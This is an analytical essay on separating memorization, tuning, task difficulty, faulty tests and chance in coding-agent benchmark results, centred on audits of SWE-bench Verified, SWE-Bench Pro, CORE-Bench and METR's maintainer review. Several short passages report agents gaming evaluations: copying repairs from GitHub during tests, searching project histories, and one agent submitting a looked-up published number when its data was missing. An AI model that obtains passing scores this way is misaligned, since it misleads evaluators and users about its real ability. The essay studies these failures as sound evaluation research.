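An agent tuned to a public benchmark can do worse on new tasks even if it memorized none of the benchmark's answers. Harder tasks, faulty tests or luck can also cause a drop, though critics often attribute it to memorization. Each cause affects some kinds of task more than others, so researchers can narrow down the explanation by giving the same agent several sets of tasks.

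### What each cause predicts

Contamination doesn't always raise a score. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites work by Magar and Schwartz in which models had memorized test items but didn't use them to answer. When a model does use a memorized answer, it gains only on the tasks it has seen. Tuning to a type of task should also help with new tasks of that type, and the advantage shrinks only when the type of task changes.

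The new tasks may also be harder or need other skills. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, SWE-Bench Pro is more difficult than its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, and adds Go, TypeScript and JavaScript to Python, so an agent could score lower just because it is weak at Go. Faulty grading can also lower scores. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or retired 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and the best agent now solves 99.4% of the revised set.

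Chance can create a gain that disappears on new tasks. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model seemed to improve after one round of training, but on 2,340 newly drawn problems the gain was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The study attributes most of the apparent gain to regression to the mean. If an exam is weighted toward problems that a model has just missed, the model will tend to do better on a second try, because some of those misses were bad luck. The training did eventually work, raising the model's score on the new problems from 8.3% to 16.7% after three rounds.

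This table shows what each cause predicts when it acts alone:

| Cause | Old tasks | Fresh tasks of the same kind | Reworded old tasks | Tasks of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Inflated | Score falls | Score falls if the model knows only the wording, but not if it knows the solution | Score falls, but no further than on fresh tasks |
| Tuning to the type or format | High | Still high | Still high if the format stays the same | Score falls |
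| Harder or different new tasks | Accurate | Score falls for most models | No change | Score falls for most models |
| Faulty grading | Too high or too low | Changes if the new grader has different faults | No change, since the grader is the same | Changes if the new grader has different faults |
| Chance, after picking the top scorer | Inflated | Score falls slightly | Part of the luck remains, since the tasks are the same | Score falls slightly |

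Memorization and tuning differ most clearly on fresh tasks of the same kind, where memorized answers are useless but practice still helps.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a repair that nobody had written when its developer finished collecting training data. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, use this fact to build a coding benchmark from recent GitHub issues. They run every model five times in the same simple scaffold, and flag any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. They also ran seven open models on both SWE-bench Verified and tasks from March and April 2025. The last column here divides the second score by the first:

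| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

Badertdinov and colleagues reasonably say contamination might have inflated some of the older scores. But they also give a reason to expect even a model that memorized nothing to score lower on the fresh tasks. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while an automated process screened the fresh ones and probably let through some that are badly described or impossible. The model that judged whether a task's tests were fair agreed with human labels only 67% of the time.

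Later results show how much fresh tasks can vary. On 48 tasks from January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% and the Chinese model GLM-5 solved 42.1%, according to AI-Radar. On 57 tasks from February, the same models solved 65.3% and 62.8%, according to the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard. Those rises of 14 and 21 points are as large as the drops attributed to contamination. Changes to the test may explain some of the increase, because the maintainers removed an 80-step limit in February and began telling agents the names of some functions that the hidden tests call. The score for Claude Code, which uses its own scaffold, rose by only 5.5 points.

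For the same reason, we can't learn much by comparing the 65.3% with the roughly 97% that Claude Opus 5 scores on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's results. Opus 5 is a newer model, and the tasks, screening and scaffold may all differ. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the maintainers have since moved to bigger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. Andriushchenko (2026) reports that the collection had 860 tasks by June, so researchers could now compare models on much larger samples.

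Sorting tasks by date has two other weaknesses. First, newer material differs from older material in topic and style, so a model may do worse on new tasks because they are unfamiliar. Braun describes studies in which a simple classifier could tell old texts from new ones without consulting the language model. Second, a new task's answer may already be public, and agents can search the web during the test. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study in which some models' scores on question-answering tests fell by 15% after researchers blocked a website that held some of the test data. SWE-rebench turns off web search in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for this reason.

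Even a perfect set of fresh bug reports couldn't rule out tuning to bug reports, because the agent would still receive an issue and a Python codebase and have to pass hidden tests, as in the tasks it practised on. Similarly, *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience, warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the whole procedure, better results on held-out tasks may reflect reuse of a template. Its creators therefore plan in advance which knowledge should carry over and what should change in the test.

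### A twin of an old test

Researchers can write new tasks to match an old test rather than wait for new ones to appear. The best-known example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI made in 2024 to match GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the best models already scored over 95%. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if their answer differed from the writer's. The team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

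The team checked how well the two sets matched in several ways. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8k problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is the most useful, because two sets can be equally hard for people without being equally hard for a language model. But both models were weak, so their results are limited evidence about the problems that only stronger models could solve.

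The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the twin. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Even the models that dropped could do arithmetic, and Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either reasoned well enough to solve new problems anyway or had cleaner training data. They lean toward the first explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

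To see whether memorization explained the drops, the researchers measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k. Scores tended to drop further for models that were more likely to generate it, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were exceptions. One version of a Mistral model had among the largest drops but was relatively unlikely to generate the text. The Llemma models had seen a few of the problems in training, but their scores showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that some developers trained on data resembling GSM8k or chose checkpoints by their GSM8k scores.

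Neither suggestion easily explains a large drop on such a similar test set, though both are plausible. Ordinary training on school arithmetic should help equally on both sets, unless the training material was derived from GSM8k's own problems. Choosing a checkpoint by its score can raise that score by chance, but GSM8k has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a score near 80% is only about 1 point. Training material built from the benchmark's own problems seems a more likely cause of the biggest drops, and it is close to contamination.

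Later work hasn't settled the question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says that GSM1k's gaps don't rule out every explanation other than contamination. Braun looked for independent evidence by training a simple classifier to distinguish a benchmark's items from matched, unseen ones using the model's internal activity. The method didn't detect contamination even in models that researchers had deliberately trained on test data, so it can't confirm or rule out memorization in other models.

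A twin test also can't detect tuning that raises scores on both the twin and the original. A model trained only on school arithmetic might score 95% on both GSM8k and its twin, GSM1k, and still be no use for accounting.

### Changing the words or the numbers

Rewording old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) used a language model to rewrite every question in GSM8k's test set while keeping the numbers and answers the same. A model that has memorized only the original wording should do worse on the rewritten questions. But a model that has memorized the solution may still produce it, so a small drop in score isn't good evidence that the training data didn't include the test questions.

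The study also deliberately contaminated a model by training it on 660 of the test questions and leaving out the other 659. Both groups come from the same test, so they have the same format and should be about equally difficult. Comparing the model's scores on them can therefore show the effect of the leak much more clearly. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because they don't know which test questions it was trained on.

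Another option is to write each problem as a template and generate new numbers for every test. This makes a memorized answer useless, but a memorized method will still work. Zhang and colleagues also point out that such variations cover only a small part of the problems one could write.

Agent tasks are harder to disguise. Rewording the report about kernS would leave SymPy's code unchanged, and a model could recognize the bug from the code. Renaming SymPy's functions would make the bug harder to recognize, but it would also keep the agent from using knowledge of SymPy that a real user would want it to have. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified, it instead probed models directly for memorized repairs.

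Developers can also check for leaks by searching their own training data for benchmark tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. It looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. The last search matters because paraphrased test items can get past a search for matching text, as Prasad and colleagues note. A thorough check can show that memorization is unlikely, but training on 1,535 original terminal tasks may still prepare an agent very well for Terminal-Bench.

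### Models that fall further than the rest

If new tasks are harder, most models should do worse on them. A model that had also memorized the old tasks should fall further than others with similar old scores. Comparing many models can therefore separate general difficulty from a cause specific to one developer. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, and took this as evidence that the developers had been gaming GSM8k.

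In Badertdinov and colleagues' comparison of seven models, the median model kept 62% of its old-task score on fresh tasks. DeepSeek's March model kept only 54%, so its fresh-task score was about 3 points lower than if it had kept 62%. It also beat DeepSeek's December model by 4.5 points on the old tasks but trailed it slightly on the fresh ones. We would expect this pattern if the March model had memorized more of the old tasks. But judging by the percentages, there were only about 105 fresh tasks, so the 3-point gap is three or four tasks and could easily be chance.

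This kind of comparison can't detect an effect that all the models share. If every developer trained on SWE-bench's public repairs, the common trend would include the effect of memorization, and no model would stand out. Zhang and colleagues could check for this using models whose training data is older than GSM8k. That check doesn't work well for difficult agent benchmarks, because models from before SWE-bench solved almost none of its tasks.

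### CORE-Bench in new fields

Testing for tuning requires a different kind of task. One of the more careful attempts uses CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data, along with a short guide. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

Once agents were scoring near the ceiling, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined how they were getting their answers. Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, including four with both problems. One question asked for the highest value on a chart, but the answer key gave the lowest. In another task, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's default colors without reproducing anything. The researchers removed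 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten new ones of the same kind. The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

They also made an "out-of-distribution" version, CORE-Bench OOD, which asks for the same kind of work in mostly different fields. They began with 30 tasks dating from the creation of the original benchmark, removed 12, edited eight and added six. After examining the tasks that agents got wrong, they removed another five. Of the final 19 tasks, ten are from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Papers in different fields tend to organize their code differently and use different software, so tricks that work for medical papers may fail in physics.

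Twelve agents took both tests, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. These are the results for the eight that used its default settings:

| Model (reasoning effort) | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Bench OOD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium) | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 92.3% | 84.2% |
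| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 97.4% | 100% |

The other four ran GPT-5.4 with different numbers of helper agents and scored 92–97% on v1.1 and 84–95% on OOD. Across all twelve, the average fell from 94.0% to 90.8%. If the high scores on v1.1 had depended mainly on memorized papers or field-specific tricks, the drop should have been much larger. The study is good evidence against narrow overfitting in these agents, at least for this kind of work.

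The evidence against moderate overfitting is weaker. The first three models in the table did better in the new fields, while GPT-5.3-Codex and most of the GPT-5.4 agents did worse. We would expect this order if newer models were more closely tuned to the benchmark. But a single OOD task is worth 5.3 points, and most of the newer agents use the same model, so the pattern may come from one or two tasks. The researchers' statistical test is also very lenient, since it treats the top five agents on OOD as indistinguishable unless their scores differ by more than 28.8 points.

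Nadgir and colleagues removed the last five tasks after reviewing only wrong answers, which could have raised the OOD scores slightly. The agents had full web access, and in at least one run on v1.1 an agent misused it. The agent's data folder was empty, so it looked up the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The final OOD results also leave out CORE-Agent, a scaffold that shares the benchmark's name and may be better adapted to the benchmark. With CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in v1.1, but GPT-5.4 solved only 51.3%. Updating a scaffold can also affect scores more than changing the field does. GPT-5.1's accuracy on v1.1 was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one.

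CORE-Bench OOD changes only the field, so it can't show whether an agent tuned to reproduce papers would be good at writing one. The study also includes a small test of usefulness, in which five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. This suggests that the skill carries over to papers outside the benchmark, although the researchers were testing themselves and had only the papers' published results to check against. The agents also judged their own work poorly. In repeated runs on v1.1, they passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence identified failures no better than chance.

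### Splitting a 20-point drop

Combining a twin test with a test on different work can give a rough estimate of each cause. Suppose an agent scores 80% on an old benchmark of Python bug reports and 60% on a new benchmark of large feature requests. These numbers, and the ones below, are invented. The developer adds two control sets, checks all the graders, and uses the same scaffold throughout:

| Task set | Score | Drop from the row above |
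|---|---|---|
| Old bug reports | 80% | |
| Control 1: fresh bug reports, equally hard | 74% | 6 points |
| Control 2: fresh feature requests, equally hard | 67% | 7 points |
| New benchmark: larger feature requests | 60% | 7 points |

The first 6 points come from memorization, plus any luck in the old score. The last 7 come from difficulty, because the type of work is the same and only its size has changed. The middle 7 might come from tuning to bug reports, but an untuned agent might also score lower on feature requests, even if people find them equally difficult. To allow for this, the developer tests a reference agent that has not been tuned to bug reports. If it scores 3 points lower on the second control set than on the first, that leaves 4 points for tuning.

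With 500 tasks in each set, the 95% margin of error on each drop is between 5 and 6 points, so the memorization effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. The 4-point estimate for tuning has a larger margin, about 8 points, because it combines the errors for both agents. Even with 2,000 tasks in each set, that margin would be about 4 points, as large as the estimate itself.

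## Why were two leading coding benchmarks withdrawn?

Memorized answers and faulty tests affected SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, and tuning may have too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor. In July it audited SWE-Bench Pro as well and retracted the recommendation. Both benchmarks are still available and some companies still report scores on them, but OpenAI no longer endorses either.

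### Stuck near 80%

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three developers rated each task, and one serious complaint was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, most often because the tests might reject a valid solution. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks they kept. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

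In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, or 10% if tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved are included.

The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining tasks could have been too hard for the models, or impossible for anyone to pass fairly. To find out which, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

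### Eighty-two faulty tasks

At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had other kinds of fault.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for pylint's class diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The maintainers' solution added a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name. That name isn't in the user's request, so an agent that writes the same function under another name fails.

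The tests for one SymPy task are too broad. SymPy's maintainers fixed three reported problems in one function with a single pull request. The benchmark's task description covers only one of those problems, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI reviewed, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82 fairly and the other 418 were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, was about three points below that. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the benchmark was saturated, meaning it could no longer reliably separate the leading agents.

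OpenAI's estimate is higher than Brand and Denain's mainly because its reviewers judged more of the hard tasks faulty. At Brand and Denain's 35% rate, 48 of the 138 tasks would have counted as faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark.

The faulty tasks also became a bigger problem as agents improved. GPT-4o failed 334 tasks, so the 82 faulty ones could explain at most a quarter of its failures. An agent scoring 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and the faulty ones could explain most of those failures.

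### Repairs from memory

OpenAI's other reason for withdrawing Verified was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI counts this as a sign of contamination, but an experienced Django programmer might remember this from the release notes.

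To look for clearer cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the correct repair and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. A separate model checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced details of some repairs. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini gave the exact change and its line numbers after GPT-5 supplied little more than the task's ID.

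This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions. But OpenAI didn't report how many repairs each model remembered, or how much their scores depended on memory. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a similar test in which models saw a task's ID and fragments of its description but none of the code. Every model showed signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific lines of the repair or details of the tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure is weaker evidence if it includes tasks where the model only named the right file, since someone who knows Django could often guess that from the description.

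According to online notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the company had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed stable as Anthropic filtered out the suspicious tasks (*Section 6*). *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic later excluded tasks with signs of memorization from its headline scores for Opus 4.7. These checks make it less likely that copied repairs explain Anthropic's gains, but they could easily miss an agent that remembers one required name, such as get_annotation, and writes the rest of the code itself.

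### From 23% to 80% in eight months

Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid both problems. The paper that introduced it, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, 18 of which are private code from startups. The other codebases have licenses that restrict their use in commercial training. A professional engineer reviewed every task, and the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* reports that the best models at first solved only about 23% of the public tasks, when they already scored above 70% on Verified.

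OpenAI's test for contamination found far less of it on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then looked for faults in the benchmark and described what it found in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In the first, AI agents examined the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews' findings on the type of fault overlapped by 74%.

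OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the description doesn't specify.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent toward the wrong behavior. In one task, the description asked for a single space and the test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.
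- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The first three faults make a task harder to pass, but low coverage makes it easier, so it shouldn't lower the highest fair score. Low coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and 9.4% according to the engineers. That leaves 23.3% of all tasks (review) or 24.7% (engineers) with faults that could block a correct solution. The highest fair score is therefore about 77% or 75%, and the top score was already 26 to 37 tasks above that.

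### What other auditors found

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI, repaired or removed 66% of the public tasks. That is more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but about half of the changes were to the grading software or environment, and many of those only stopped irrelevant tests from running. The main fault, an unstated requirement or a contradictory description, affected 156 tasks (21%), which is close to OpenAI's estimate of the tasks that could reject correct work.

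Some repairs show that agents had been failing because of flaws in the tasks. In one task, the hidden test expected an application's name without the ending ".app", which the instructions didn't mention. No agent had passed it, but all five that the researchers tested passed once the instructions included that requirement. The researchers examined 27 such repairs. Every earlier agent setup had failed 18 of the original tasks, and all the leading agents now solve 15 of those 18. If the agents had memorized most of the original solutions, they should have passed more of these tasks before the repairs.

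Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI models to check whether each task's tests might reject a correct solution. A task counted as flawed only if both models flagged it, as they did for 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of Verified. On tasks that people had already labeled, the two models caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones, although the good ones were all clear cases from Verified.

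They also checked the Verified results by running code. A model loosened the tests that seemed too strict, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test can let more patches pass, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches passed those, mostly on five tasks. Passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct, but the difference supports the view that strict tests were rejecting correct patches.

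Tests can also pass incomplete work. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for stated requirements that a passing patch might have missed and write new tests for them. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and had a second agent check that the task required the behavior being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of 4,487 patches that had passed the original tests were wrong. That figure combines five benchmarks, including Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so the rate on either of these two may be quite different. Still, their scores could be too low on some tasks and too high on others, and the size of each error can't be determined from the average score.

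### Scores above the ceiling

Newer models have scored well above both ceilings. Agentpedia lists 95.0% on Verified for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. FutureSearch reports 93.0% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Fable 5.2, citing the system card that Anthropic published in November. To reach 95.0% on Verified, an agent must pass at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. If Anthropic used the original public tasks for SWE-Bench Pro, a score of 93.0% would also require passing about 70% of the tasks with blocking faults.

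An agent may pass a faulty task because it remembers what the hidden tests require, but it can also pass by studying the surrounding code and picking the name or error message that the maintainers would have picked. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 published agents on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Nearly every top agent passed a few flagged tasks, which suggests that the choices those tasks required were natural ones.

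This table shows what happens to the ceilings if agents can pass 31% of the tasks with blocking faults:

| | Verified | Pro, agent-assisted review | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with blocking faults | 16.4% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Ceiling if agents pass none of them | 84% | 77% | 75% |
| Ceiling if agents pass 31% of them | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Top score cited in the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
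| Later score | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The 80.3% score that looked suspicious on SWE-Bench Pro is now below the ceiling, but the later scores are still above it. The 31% is uncertain, because some of those passes may have come from memory and newer agents may be better at working out what a project's maintainers would do.

An engineer could give one task several fault labels, so a task that OpenAI counted as low-coverage might also have an overly strict test. OpenAI reviewed only the tasks that looked suspicious, so it may have missed faults elsewhere. Published scores don't always cover the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 484 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

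Agents can also look up the answer during the test. CAIS found that agents on SWE-Bench Pro could search the project's history for the repair or download a fixed version of the code. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks equal almost 16 points on the public set, much more than the 4 or 5 points by which the 80.3% exceeded the stricter ceilings. Developers may have blocked such lookups in their own runs, but readers can't tell from a high score alone whether an agent inferred a detail, remembered it or found it online.

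### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it questioned. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially developers of open models. The 80.3% that OpenAI cited for SWE-Bench Pro matches the score Agentpedia lists for Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI published its retraction on July 8, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

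Dropping SWE-Bench Pro had already helped OpenAI in one ranking. In mid-June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's coding index and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests.

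The faults are real regardless of OpenAI's interests. Anyone can check the pylint and SymPy examples, and OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones. Scale AI had good reason to defend SWE-Bench Pro, yet its researchers also found hundreds of tasks to repair or remove. OpenAI's interests matter more for which benchmarks it chose to audit, and when. When it recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, it had not reviewed the benchmark for faults as thoroughly as it did five months later.

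### Where tuning comes in

Neither audit tested whether developers had tuned their agents to the benchmarks. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful progress in real software development and increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen. Its findings that the tests were faulty and that models remembered some answers partly support this conclusion, but OpenAI didn't compare models with more and less exposure to the benchmark or test models on users' own work.

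SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks offer a rough check on memorization, since public training data shouldn't include their solutions. In the SWE-Bench Pro paper, the best models solved fewer than 45% of the public tasks and fewer than 20% of the private ones. By September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's standard leaderboard with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*. If memorized solutions had driven the improvement, the gap between the two sets should have widened, but it shrank from roughly 25 points to 10. Changes in the test setup could explain some of that, but a rise of more than 30 points on private code is good evidence that agents improved at this kind of task.

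It's weaker evidence against tuning, because practice on similar tasks should help with both sets. Choosing a scaffold to suit the model can also raise a score. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 37.4% with CAIS's standard scaffold and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. A customer who uses Codex gets that benefit too. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored slightly higher with CAIS's scaffold than in Anthropic's published result.

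Training tasks built from GitHub pull requests probably have faults in their tests similar to those in the two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on thousands of such tasks would reward a model for guessing the names, messages and extra features that maintainers happened to choose. This tuning would raise scores on both public and private tasks without any memorized answers. Some of this skill is useful, since programmers should follow a project's conventions, but a user who asked for one repair may not want two more. Passing the tests is also a limited achievement, since METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches it studied.

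No one has measured how much this kind of guessing adds to scores. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the missing details from the task description, with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that supplies the details correctly without seeing the code has probably memorized them. To detect tuning, researchers could repeat the test on private code with two copies of a model, only one of them trained on tasks built from pull requests. If the copy with this training was much better at guessing unstated details but no better at the repairs users asked for, the training would have raised its score without making it more useful.

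## Do solutions that pass the tests satisfy the people who would use them?

The maintainers who decide what goes into a software project might refuse a patch that passes every test. Such patches make a benchmark score too high, whereas faulty tests that reject correct work make it too low. Researchers can find out how common these patches are by showing passing patches to maintainers. The research organization METR published the most careful study of this kind on March 10, 2026.

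### Four maintainers, 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. These patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people and which from AI agents.

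The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR made the reviews more lenient than real ones by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

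METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI's audit suggests that such mistakes are more common. If so, the true gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept is somewhat smaller than METR's figure.

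### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste, so some rejections of AI-written patches must also reflect the reviewer more than the patch. METR corrects for this by dividing each agent's merge rate by 0.68.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 24 of those 60 patches. The raw merge rate is 24%, which is 36 points below the test score. But an agent whose work was as good as the human patches would have a merge rate of only 68%. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives 35%, so the corrected gap is 25 points.

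These invented numbers are close to the real averages. METR found a gap of 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches. The correction raises that 40% to 58%, so maintainers would not merge about 42% of passing patches, which METR calls "roughly half".

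The correction is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's own margins don't account for this. The share of passing patches that aren't good enough could therefore be from about 27% to 51%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since their projects contain them, which would make the agents look worse by comparison.

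Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, and they sometimes do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. If METR's reviewers accepted one in ten of the unacceptable patches, the share of passing patches that aren't good enough would rise from 42% to about 48%.

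### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Code quality problems, such as wordy code or a style that doesn't match the project's, were the mildest. Patches that broke other parts of the software were more serious, and the worst were core functionality failures, where the patch had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, core functionality failures made up a meaningful share of the rejections.

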